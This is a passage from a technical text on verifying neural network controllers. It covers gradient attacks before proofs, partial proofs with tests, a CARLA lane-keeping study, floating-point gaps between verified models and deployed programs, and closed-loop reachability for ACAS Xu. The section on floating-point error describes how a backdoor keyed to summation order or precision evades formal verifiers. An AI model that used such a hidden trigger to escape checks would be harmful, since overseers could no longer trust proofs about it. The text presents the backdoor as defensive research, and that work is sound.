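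When a large model controls a robot, engineers can mostly prove things only about the ordinary code around the model. OpenVLA outputs each component of a movement as one of 256 fixed values, so every command lies within a known range whatever the weights are. A few lines of code that cap the speed of an arm are as easy to verify as the height function. Such proofs hold for a model of any size and can put a bound on how hard the arm hits something, but they don't show that the arm will reach for a cup rather than the person holding it.

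## Using tests and proofs on the same network

If a verifier can handle at least part of a network's input set, engineers can use it to cover some of the gaps between tested inputs, and use tests to investigate some of the checks it leaves undecided.

### Attack first, then prove

Time spent trying to prove a false property is wasted, so it makes sense to spend a few seconds looking for a counterexample with a fast method before starting a slow proof attempt.

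The usual fast way to search for a counterexample is a gradient attack. The gradient measures how much the output changes for a small change in each input value, and computing it takes about as long as running the network a few times. Given the network, the set X of inputs and the property, the attack starts at a random point in X and moves each input value a small step in the direction that brings the property closer to failing. If a step leaves X, the attack moves to the nearest point in X. It repeats this until it finds a counterexample or reaches its step limit.

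An attack can disprove the false claim that the limiter from the section on proofs, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never exceeds 0.4 when x is between −1 and 1, but only from some starting points. At x = 0.1, the slope is 1, so two steps of 0.2 take the attack to x = 0.5, where y is 0.5 and the claim fails. At x = −0.5, the slope is 0, so the attack doesn't move. Half of all starting points have this problem, so attackers restart many times. The probability that ten random starts all fail is 1 in 1,024.

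If the claim is that y never exceeds 0.5, every attack fails because the claim is true. The verifier then proves it by splitting the range at 0. The possible results are a counterexample, a proof or no decision.

Running an attack before attempting a proof can save a lot of time. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 checks in the main part of the 2026 competition, and more than a third of them ended with a counterexample. Reluplex took 11 hours to find a counterexample to property 8 of the ACAS Xu networks, and a gradient attack might have found one much sooner.

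Attacks work badly on networks with large flat regions. The traffic sign networks that jump between −1 and 1 are an extreme case, because their true slope is zero almost everywhere and an attacker needs a substitute. Counterexamples from a solver can be wrong. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) cites a report that Reluplex occasionally produced false counterexamples because of floating-point error. Engineers should therefore run the network on each counterexample before acting on it.

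### Proving some cells and testing the rest

If a verifier runs out of time, engineers can still use what it has proved. *Conditional Model Checking* (2011) introduced this idea for ordinary software. When the verifier stops early, it outputs a condition that describes the part of the program's behaviour it has verified. Another verifier or a testing tool can then work on the rest.

*Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* (Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim, 2015) presents a method for testing only the behaviour that a verifier has not proved correct. The method uses a program and a condition to produce a residual program, which contains only the unverified behaviour. In one example, a flag determines whether the program computes the sign of a number or whether the number is odd or even, and the result must never be negative. The verifier could not reason about the remainder operation in the odd-or-even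 branch, so it proved only the sign branch. The residual program leaves out the sign branch, and the testing tool checks the odd-or-even branch. Czech and colleagues proved that a residual program built this way violates an assertion exactly when the original does. They also tried slicing, which deletes every statement that cannot affect an unproved assertion.

On five of seven small programs, a partial proof followed by tests took less time than a complete proof. For the slowest program, the time fell from 72 seconds to 51. Slicing usually reduced the number of tests, in one case from 48 to 28. But building the residual program takes time, and on four of the seven programs, testing the whole program after the partial proof was quickest.

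The method can also miss errors when the verifier proves code under a false assumption, because removing the proved code before testing also removes the tests that could have exposed the assumption. The verifier assumed that whole numbers never overflow, and the testing tool found overflow errors only in code that was still in the program it received. It would have missed the overflow in the 16-bit height function if that function had been removed, so testers should keep some tests for the proved part.

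Researchers divide a neural network's set of inputs into cells because the network has no branches that an engineer can usefully delete. *Fairify* (2022) does this for fairness properties, which compare the network's answers on pairs of inputs. It cuts the range of each input variable into pieces and gives each combination of pieces, or cell, to a solver. One counterexample refutes the property, but a full proof has to cover every cell, as in branch and bound. *Fairify* also shuffles the cells so that a run with a time limit examines different parts of the input space.

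For the limiter, a verifier that uses only intervals can prove the claim for x between −1 and 0.5, but not for x above 0.5. The proof covers three quarters of the inputs, so testers can concentrate on the remaining quarter.

Dividing the input space into cells of equal size wastes effort where the property is easy to prove. The method in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) splits a cell only if its output bounds come too close to the unsafe values. For a small network with two inputs, this needed 4,095 cells, 3.67% of the number in a uniform division, and took 7.28% of the time. For networks that choose among actions, the method in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) splits a cell until only one action is possible in it or it reaches a minimum size. The undecided cells lie mostly along the boundaries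 between actions, so testers can concentrate on those areas.

Tests can also help the verifier within a cell. *Research on Enhancing the Reliability of Neural Network-Based Systems* (Liu, 2023) uses tests to derive a simplified network for a given set of inputs and then verifies it. In trials on ACAS Xu, narrower input sets gave smaller networks. A neuron that was off in every test may still switch on for an untested input, so a proof about the simplified network applies to the original only if someone also proves that the simplification makes no difference within the cell.

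When a network has few input variables, testing alone can amount to a proof. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* adds a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to a point on a grid. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, and running it on all of them shows whether any given property holds. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs is rounded to one of 30 values, there are 24.3 million combinations, which is manageable for such a small network. But the rounded network gives the same advice for all inputs that round to the same point, and each additional input variable multiplies the number of points by 30.

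A cell's volume is a poor guide to how often the system will encounter inputs in it, whichever method produced the cell. Testers should therefore draw the remaining tests from the operational profile, restricted to the unproved cells.

### Letting a solver write the tests

Czech and colleagues used KLEE, a testing tool that relies on concolic (concrete and symbolic) testing. KLEE runs a program on one input and records the branches the program takes. It then picks a branch the program did not take and uses a constraint solver to find an input that would lead there.

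Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to networks by treating each ReLU neuron as a branch. Their tool, DeepConcolic, needs the network, at least one initial image, a collection of labelled images and a list of coverage targets. A target might be that some test switches a particular neuron on. The tool then works as follows:

1. It runs the existing tests and picks the unmet target that is closest to being met. For neuron coverage, this is the neuron whose total is least far below zero, after scaling for the typical values in its layer.
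2. It takes the test that came closest and keeps every neuron in the earlier layers on or off, as it was in that test. This reduces the relevant part of the network to linear equations, and a solver can find the nearest input that switches the chosen neuron on.
3. It adds the new input to the tests unless the input is too far from every labelled image.
4. It repeats these steps until it has met every target or given up on the rest.

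For example, testing the limiter with x = 0.3 gives the second neuron a total of −0.2, so the neuron is off. It switches on only when x − 0.5 is at least 0, and the nearest input that does this is x = 0.5.

DeepConcolic outputs a set of test images and treats the label of the nearest labelled image as the right answer for each one. On handwritten digits, its tests covered 97.6% of the neurons, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours. When DeepConcolic could change all pixels slightly, 13.93% of its digit tests caused a misclassification, compared with 0.79% of its tests on small colour photographs.

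High coverage is weak evidence for the method, because coverage scores are a poor guide to faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also considers concolic testing limited because it focuses on neuron activations, which the paper calls a shallow representation of a network's behaviour. The solver can also miss inputs that would switch the chosen neuron on, because finding no solution in step 2 rules out only one activation pattern of the earlier neurons. The oracle may also misjudge some results, because Sun and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a change that large could sometimes alter the right answer.

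A directed search is more useful when it targets something more closely related to safety. Sun and colleagues also searched for pairs of similar images on which the network's outputs differ sharply, as measured by the slope (the change in the output divided by the change in the input). Around one image of a digit, a million random pairs gave slopes of up to 3.23, while their search found a slope of 10.38.

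### Retraining on counterexamples

Once developers know the right answer for a counterexample, they can add it to the training data and to the regression suite, the tests they rerun after every change. Guidance from the University of York suggests "amplifying" counterexamples from verifiers before retraining. A single point has little influence among many thousands of training examples, so developers can generate similar inputs and label those too.

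In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each advisory is safe and approximated the edges of these regions with straight lines so that Reluplex could use them. They found thousands of counterexamples, which are inputs on which their networks gave unsafe advice. When there are this many, developers have to find out whether they come from thousands of separate mistakes or from a few that each cover many inputs.

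Before retraining, an engineer should check that the network is at fault. Training the ACAS Xu networks to satisfy the badly chosen property 2, for example, could have made them worse. After retraining, the engineer has to rerun the attack and the proof on the new weights.

A network retrained on the counterexamples in its regression suite may learn those inputs but still fail on nearby ones. Passing the suite is then weak evidence that the fault is gone. Developers can get better evidence by keeping some counterexamples out of the training data and testing the network on them, though this does not give them a failure rate.

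### Extending test results between tested points

If neither the network nor the right answer can change too quickly, an engineer can calculate how large the error could be between tests. Call the network f and the right answer t. Let e be the largest error at any point on a grid of tests, and r the greatest distance from any input to the nearest grid point. Let L₁ be a limit on the slope of the network, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L₁d. L₂ is the same kind of limit for the right answer. If g is the grid point nearest to x, then

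|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(g)| + |f(g) − t(g)| + |t(g) − t(x)| ≤ L₁r + e + L₂r.

The error is therefore at most e + (L₁ + L₂)r everywhere. With e = 0.5, L₁ = 3, L₂ = 2 and r = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0. Half of this comes from the gaps between tests. To reduce the limit to 0.6, the tester needs a grid five times as fine, which means 3,125 times as many tests for a network with five inputs.

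Testing provides e, but it cannot provide L₁, because the steepest slope in a sample may be far below the true maximum. In this example, replacing L₁ with 3.23, the steepest slope from the million random pairs, would give a limit of 1.02. The slope of 10.38 from the directed search gives a limit of 1.74, and even that slope may not be the steepest. A valid L₁ has to come from a calculation on the weights, such as bound propagation.

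L₂ is an assumption about the world. For a collision avoidance table, L₂ follows from the scores and the rule for interpolating between them. No finite L₂ exists for a pedestrian detector, because the right answer jumps from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian".

One slope limit for the whole input space is also crude, because a network may be steep in one region and nearly flat in another. Engineers can instead prove a separate error limit for each region. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents such a method from Collins Aerospace. Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Developers usually bound the generalisation error statistically, with a stated confidence, whereas the Collins method aims for a mathematical guarantee.

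The method divides the input space into regions, and a solver based on abstract interpretation tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. Where a proof fails, the method samples or generates more data and divides the region more finely, using heuristics to keep the amount of new data small. Collins has applied it to a neural network that performs an avionics function. It is meant for networks with a few well-defined inputs, each within a known range. As with L₂, any such guarantee needs some knowledge of the right answer between the data points, which a solver cannot deduce from the network.

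Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied a network that estimates a camera's sideways position and viewing angle from a small grey image of a road. They modelled the scene with a formula that draws the image for every position and angle, so they knew the right answer for each image. They divided the positions and angles into 960,000 tiles. For each tile, they calculated the range of every pixel and used mixed-integer programming to find the range of the network's outputs. They compared this range with the range of right answers to get an upper limit on the error. The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

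Among images sampled within each tile, the largest measured error in position was 9.12 units, or about 46 centimetres. The proved limit was 12.66 units, or 63 centimetres, so the true worst error must lie between the two. For the viewing angle, the figures were 4.08 and 7.13 degrees. The proved limit on the position error is below 2.65 units for 99% of the space, so the worst case is unusual.

Smaller tiles give tighter error limits, because the right answer varies within a tile and even a perfect network would get a limit as wide as the tile. Larger tiles do not always save time, because they leave more neurons unstable, which makes each calculation harder. The proof covers a road generated from a formula, with no shadows or other vehicles.

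### Tests and proofs in the CARLA steering study

Ghalan and colleagues compared proofs about their steering networks with test drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used a highway and an urban arterial with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Whenever a car strayed during training, a conventional controller supplied the correct steering and they added the example to the training data, which is a form of retraining on counterexamples. They began the proofs only once each network could stay in its lane in all the conditions it was trained on.

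The limit for the proofs comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. If the steering is wrong by a constant small angle Δδ for T seconds, the car drifts sideways by

v²T²Δδ / 2L,

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. At 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour), with L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. The researchers express this tolerance as 0.0120 of the maximum steering angle of 70 degrees. They chose T by observing how much steering bias made cars leave their lane on the highway, and used the same value for the arterial.

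For the proofs, they used the blended images described earlier, at camera positions (poses) about 14 metres apart, with 133 poses on the arterial. They divided the blend strength at each pose into 16 ranges and used CROWN to calculate how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. They then averaged this deviation over all the poses, because a brief error that soon reverses has little effect on the car's path. A network passes if the average stays within the tolerance for every possible choice of strengths, including a different strength at each pose. An earlier criterion, based on the worst single pose, had rejected networks that drove well.

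The table shows the results. Each drive consisted of three laps with the condition at full strength. The lane error is the largest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane.

| Road | Training | Condition | Drive | Largest lane error | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Clear | Passed | 0.28 m | Trivial |
| Highway | Clear | Fog | Passed | 0.40 m | Passed |
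| Highway | Clear | Night | Failed | Left lane | Refused |
| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Failed | Left lane | Refused |
| Highway | Mixed | Clear | Passed | 0.12 m | Trivial |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | Passed | 0.11 m | Passed |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | Passed | 0.26 m | Passed |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | Passed | 0.16 m | Passed |
| Arterial | Clear | Clear | Passed | 0.42 m | Trivial |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | Failed | Left lane | Refused |
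| Arterial | Clear | Night | Failed | Left lane | Refused |
| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | Failed | Left lane | Refused |
| Arterial | Mixed | Clear | Passed | 0.40 m | Trivial |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | Passed | 0.59 m | Refused |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | Passed | 0.30 m | Refused |
| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | Passed | 0.67 m | Passed |

The four proofs for clear weather are trivial because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition. In the other 12 rows, the results of the drive and the proof match in ten, and no network that passed the proof left its lane.

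This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The highway drives are not an independent check, because they supplied the value of T. The networks with mixed training were certain to pass their drives, because the researchers kept training them until they did. The fairest test is therefore the network with clear training on the arterial. It left its lane in all three degraded conditions, and the proof also failed in all three.

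The last row of the table also shows that a network can pass a proof with little margin, since that car used practically the whole 0.668 metres. The tolerance is based on the whole distance being available to absorb the effect of the disturbance, but the same network already strayed by 0.40 metres in clear weather.

### Failures at strengths nobody drove

Ghalan and colleagues also conclude that, for two of the refusals on the arterial (those of the network with clear training in fog and in low sun), the failure lay between the test cases. At full strength, the average steering bias was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a calculation at full strength alone would have passed both. At the worst single strength, the bias was 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (strength 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (strength 0.60). The researchers say this explains why the cars left their lane.

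The bias at strengths of 0.41 and 0.60 cannot explain the failures, because both cars left their lane at full strength and never received images at those lower strengths. At full strength, the criterion predicts that both cars would stay in their lane, but both left it on every lap. The highway network with clear training appears to be a third such case in low sun. It also failed at full strength, but its bias exceeded the tolerance only when the strength varied along the road. If so, the criterion misses at least three of the five failures under the conditions in which the cars drove.

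There are several possible reasons. A steering error of the tolerated size would use up the lane margin in less than two seconds, while a lap of the arterial takes about four minutes. A bias to the left in one bend and to the right in another can cancel out in the average, although either could put the car out of its lane. The network had also strayed by up to 0.42 metres in clear weather, so it had less room than the tolerance is based on. And a car that starts to drift may reach positions that are not among the captured poses. The published results don't show which of these mattered.

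The networks may still be worse at intermediate strengths, but nobody has tested their driving under those conditions. The evidence for fog is very weak, because reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would raise the tolerance by 1.1%, enough to cancel the 1% excess. Low sun has a much larger excess, so it is a better candidate for a test drive. Ghalan and colleagues plan to investigate these strengths in simulation. The drives should use properly rendered intermediate conditions as well as blended images, because the two may affect the network differently.

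The two disagreements in the table concern the arterial network with mixed training, which drove well in fog and at night but failed the proof. Its bias stays within tolerance when the strength is the same at every pose, but when the strength can vary between poses, the bias reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The researchers found actual choices of strength that produce these values, so loose bounds did not cause the failures, and a better verifier would not remove them.

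Such choices are implausible on a real road, because the fog and darkness would each have to change every 14 metres in whatever way pushes the steering furthest to one side. The proof therefore covers more inputs than the ODD requires. Engineers could limit how much their strength may change from one pose to the next, but they could not then calculate the worst case for each pose separately.

The refusal in fog may still be a useful warning. The researchers trained 16 more networks for the arterial. These networks drove 83 laps against a stricter limit, and none passed. Even their large teacher network used 70% to 77% of the lane margin in fog.

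Testers can find the worst combination of ten strengths at each of 133 poses by running the network on 1,330 images. The criterion is an average over fixed poses, so the worst combination has the worst strength at each pose. Ghalan and colleagues argue that testing could never match the proof because there are 10¹³³ combinations, but that number matters only if testers have to drive every combination. The proof also covers the strengths between the ten levels. Neither method covers the 14 metres of road between one pose and the next.

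## From the verified model to the deployed program

A proof about a neural network usually treats it as a function over exact real numbers, but a car or an aircraft runs a program that approximates this function with rounded numbers. Rounding errors and bugs in that program can make it violate a proved property, and rounding errors and bugs in the verifier can make the proof itself wrong.

### Steps between training and the processor

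Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and then export it to a standard format such as ONNX, which the tools in the verification competition also read. Export can change the outputs if the framework and the format define an operation slightly differently, such as padding the edges of an image. It can also leave out steps that the training code did separately, such as rescaling the inputs.

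Quantisation replaces the weights, and often the values passed between layers, with numbers from a small, evenly spaced set, commonly of 256. This saves memory and time, but the errors can be much larger than ordinary rounding errors. For example, the limiter from the section on proofs, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never exceeds 0.5. If the quantised version stores biases in steps of 0.03, the nearest value to −0.5 is −0.51. The network then returns 0.51 for every x from 0.51 upwards, which breaks the proved property. Engineers can avoid this by verifying the network after quantising it.

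A compiler then translates the program into machine code. Tests with Csmith found that C compilers sometimes produce wrong code, and even a correct compiler can change a result slightly, for example by using an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. The arithmetic for each layer usually comes from an inference library, which is software for running trained networks and may have several routines for the same layer. The processor determines which number formats are available and how many additions run in parallel. Some accelerators use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 256 is 258.

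### How the order of additions changes a result

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a neuron has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and then subtract 100. The exact total is 0.8. If the machine works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, loses the second 0.4 in the same way, and gets a total of 0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101, and the total is 1.

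Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give binary examples in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1, but fails in the same way at 2⁵³. A parallel processor splits a long sum among many units, so the order of additions depends on the hardware, the library and the batch size (how many images the program processes at once). On some systems the order varies from run to run.

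### Counterexamples to proved properties

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs on which a real program breaks a property that a verifier claims to have proved. They trained one small network to classify handwritten digits and another to classify colour photographs. The property was local robustness, and the verifier was MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming. For each image, the search had three steps:

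1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. Multiplying the brightness by a factor less than 0.0000001 smaller would have made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this image on which the right answer had almost the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that variation, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and kept the changes that reduced the lead in the real program. They repeated this up to 1,000 times.

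The experiment covered five PyTorch routines, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. Using 32 images from each collection gave 320 cases, and the search found a counterexample in 82 of them. A fast routine based on the Winograd algorithm, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The search chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these figures are not a failure rate for ordinary images. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Loose bounds do not guarantee a sound proof either, since Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN's proof was false on all five routines. They warn against proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown that such a margin is enough.

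An attacker who controls the weights can make the deployed program differ from the verified function as much as they like. Szász and colleagues added a small detector to a digit classifier. The detector is a neuron that computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, with a detector that depends on the order of additions, classified 0.11% correctly on a graphics processor when PyTorch handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten.

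The researchers ran ten verifier configurations on these networks. All ten detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest order-dependent network, and four detected it in a harder one. None detected it in the hardest one or in the network that depends on precision. The detector in the hardest network adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In that order the total is 512, but if the program starts with 2⁵³, every 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. A verifier that follows the first order gets an interval containing only 512. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the exact total is also 512.

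Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce weights like these, and none of the eight environments tested triggered the hardest network. The attack therefore matters most to a company that buys a network from an outside supplier, because a proof about the exact function can't rule out such a backdoor.

### Testing and checking the verifier

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every check on the vision transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Comparing the tools had not exposed the error because no other tool had found a counterexample.

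Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by training networks to have known counterexamples that attacks would be unlikely to find. They picked a random permitted change to an input and a random wrong answer, then trained the network to give that answer, by a small margin, on the changed input and to resist gradient attacks everywhere else in the permitted range. Afterwards they ran a stronger attack and discarded any planted counterexample it found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included ordinary checks so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

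In the 2025 competition version of the benchmark, as Kaulen and colleagues describe it, every property was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 checks. CORA found none of the counterexamples but made no false claims, which is the right behaviour for a sound but incomplete tool. Passing the tests in such a benchmark doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

When two tools disagree, rounding can make it hard to decide which is wrong. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the specified limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only when they allow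 a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample earns points but doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the platform.

A more direct safeguard is a proof certificate of the kind that Gokavarapu describes. A Farkas certificate, for example, shows that a list of linear inequalities has no common solution. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose the verifier must exclude outputs of 1.1 or more. If p and q are the outputs of the two neurons, a counterexample would have to satisfy:

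p − x/2 ≤ 0.5
q + x/2 ≤ 0.5
−p − q ≤ −1.1

The certificate consists of a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. The variables cancel, which leaves 0 ≤ −0.1. This is impossible, so there is no counterexample.

For a complete proof, the checker must also confirm that the inequalities follow from the network and that the regions cover the whole input set. Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing method of producing proofs depends on a specific verifier, so it can't be used to check most other tools. A certificate for the exact function doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program.

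### Including rounding error in the bounds

If a program always adds in the same order, a verifier can do the same additions with intervals, rounding every endpoint outwards. Szász and colleagues proved that the resulting interval contains the program's output. The verifier must also use the program's precision and rounding rules.

When the order is unknown, engineers can use a standard bound from numerical analysis. If a neuron adds n terms, and the absolute values of the terms add up to S, the rounding error is at most about

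n × u × S,

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in 32-bit arithmetic. A typical neuron in the ACAS Xu prototype has 50 inputs and a bias. If S is 100, the error is at most 51 × 0.00000006 × 100, or about 0.0003, whatever the order. For the detector with 512 ones, the same formula in 64-bit arithmetic allows an error of about 1,000. A verifier that used it would answer "unknown" instead of claiming a false proof.

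The verifier has to carry these errors through the later layers, which widens the bounds and leaves more properties undecided. The formula also assumes that the program computes each sum directly, which a Winograd routine doesn't do. Jia and Rinard suggest that sound verifiers come with a statement of which implementations their results cover.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of summation order, because integer sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit from floating-point hardware. If all weights and layer values are multiples of 0.01, and the biases are multiples of 0.0001, every exact total is a multiple of 0.0001. As long as the rounding error is below 0.00005, the program can recover the exact total by rounding to the nearest such multiple. However, coarse steps between the allowed values can make the network harder to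 verify, as with the traffic sign networks whose weights are all ±1.

### Checking the program on its target

Bounds that allow for rounding are useful only if the program stays within the assumed error. Engineers can show that it does by proving a contract for each layer's code with a tool like Caveat, or by conventional testing. This is realistic for simple code written for the purpose, but much less so for a graphics library whose source code they can't see.

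In a back-to-back test, engineers run the original model and the target program on the same inputs and compare the outputs, with the model as the oracle. This quickly reveals gross errors, such as omitting the rescaling or selecting the wrong one of the 40 HCAS networks.

A proof can supply the tolerance for comparing the deployed program's scores with the verified model's. If a verifier has proved that the right advisory's score leads by at least 0.02 for every input in a set, the program will choose the same advisory on those inputs as long as each of its scores differs from the model's by less than 0.01. If many independent comparisons stay within this tolerance, engineers can put an upper bound on how often the program exceeds it, but they can't claim that it never does. They should also test inputs near the boundaries between advisories, and run the tests on the released program with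 the same hardware and batch size as in operation.

Avionics developers who want to rely on a tool without checking its output must qualify it under DO-330, the companion standard to DO-178C for software tools. Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool meets its requirements, and it has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A program that converts a network into flight code could insert an error, so it needs TQL-1 for software at assurance level A. A verifier can only miss an error, so it usually needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results also justify omitting other activities for software at level A or B. α,β-CROWN would be hard to qualify because it relies on PyTorch, GPU software and sometimes the commercial solver Gurobi, but a small certificate checker should be much easier to qualify.

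According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies a similar principle to training software. Developers have to qualify the training environment only if they claim certification credit for it, and EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible. They must document every transformation between training and inference and show that none of them degrades the model. If they change the inference platform, they must work out which evidence to reassess.

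The table shows which remedies apply to each link in the chain.

| Link | Main remedies | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Certificates with a qualified checker; soundness benchmarks | Bugs in tools that produce no certificates |
| Export | Verifying the exported file; back-to-back tests | Steps outside the file that fail only on rare inputs |
| Quantisation | Verifying the quantised network | Accuracy lost outside the proved properties, which needs new tests |
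| Compilation | A verified compiler or inspection of its output; tests on the target | Wrong code on untested inputs, if engineers rely on tests alone |
| Inference library | Bounds that include rounding error; proof and testing of the code | Closed libraries and routines the bounds do not model |
| Processor | Fixed number formats; back-to-back tests on the target | Hardware faults, such as a memory error that changes a weight |

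For a network as small as the ACAS Xu prototype, engineers could plausibly prove most of these links by writing simple code that adds in a fixed order on a single processor core. A large image network on a graphics processor, however, usually depends on library routines chosen for speed. Szász and colleagues believe that verifying deployed programs will require prohibitive amounts of computation without strong assumptions about the platform. Until engineers can justify such assumptions, back-to-back tests will provide most of the evidence that the program matches the verified model.

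## From the network to the whole system

A car can leave its lane even if engineers have proved that its steering network is never wrong by more than one degree and have shown that the program in the car matches the network. In the CARLA study, a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees was enough to use up the lane margin in 1.85 seconds. The proof covers each image separately, but the car's position depends on every steering command so far, and small errors in the same direction add up.

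A network's later outputs can also correct its earlier errors. If a wrong output for one image makes the car drift, the output for the next may steer it back. The outcome depends on the network, the vehicle's motion and the time between decisions, so engineers have to analyse all three together as a closed loop.

### Following every possible path

Closed-loop reachability calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach from given starting states. A state is a list of the quantities needed to predict what happens next, such as positions, headings and speeds. The calculation repeats a cycle:

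1. Take a set of states.
2. Use bound propagation, or a similar method, to find every command the network could give in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision.
4. Check whether the system could be in an unsafe state at any point on the way. If not, start again with the new set.

If no possible unsafe state appears in any cycle, the system is safe for the period covered. However, the calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each cycle.

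Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and once a second a network moves it half of the way back. The new offset is x − x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range halves every second and is 3 centimetres either side of the centre after five seconds. A simple interval calculation treats x and the correction as unrelated, so it subtracts the range −0.5 to 0.5 from the range −1 to 1 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. This calculated range grows by half every second and reaches 7.6 metres either side after five seconds.

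Splitting the starting range helps here, as it does for a single network. If the verifier divides it into 100 pieces, each 2 centimetres wide, the calculated range after five seconds is about 11 centimetres either side. Each piece still grows, but it starts small, and its centre moves towards the middle of the lane.

### A proof for most starting positions

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* applies this method to the ACAS Xu prototype. Both aircraft fly at the same height, so only five of the 45 networks are involved. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600. An encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range, which the researchers expect to take at most 20 seconds. The aircraft are considered to have collided if they are less than 500 feet apart.

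The verifier starts with a small box of positions and headings and makes a new box for each advisory the network might give. Five advisories and 20 decisions could produce 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion, so the researchers keep at most five at a time by merging the closest boxes that share an advisory. A merged box contains states that were in neither of the originals, which adds to the over-approximation.

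The aircraft also move between decisions. A head-on intruder gets 1,300 feet closer every second, while the collision circle is only 1,000 feet across, so the intruder could pass through it between two checks one second apart. The researchers rule this out with validated simulation. Despite its name, the method is a proof technique and involves no test runs. It takes a box of starting states and the equations of motion, and calculates a box guaranteed to contain every solution throughout a time interval, allowing for the error of the numerical method. The verifier checks this box for collisions. A second, tighter box contains every possible state at the end of the interval, and the next cycle starts from there. The researchers object that Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof is not fully sound, because it checks only separate instants.

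The researchers divided the starting states into 198,764 cells and split each undecided cell up to twice. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The figure was only about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right.

The other 9.7% are undecided, but some of them would be unsafe with any network. In this model, the first advisory takes effect after a one-second delay. If an intruder appears dead ahead at 8,000 feet and flies straight at the ownship, the equations of motion show that even an immediate strong turn leaves the aircraft only about 485 feet apart at their closest. A better verifier can't help in such a case, but longer-range sensors could.

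### Searching backwards from a collision

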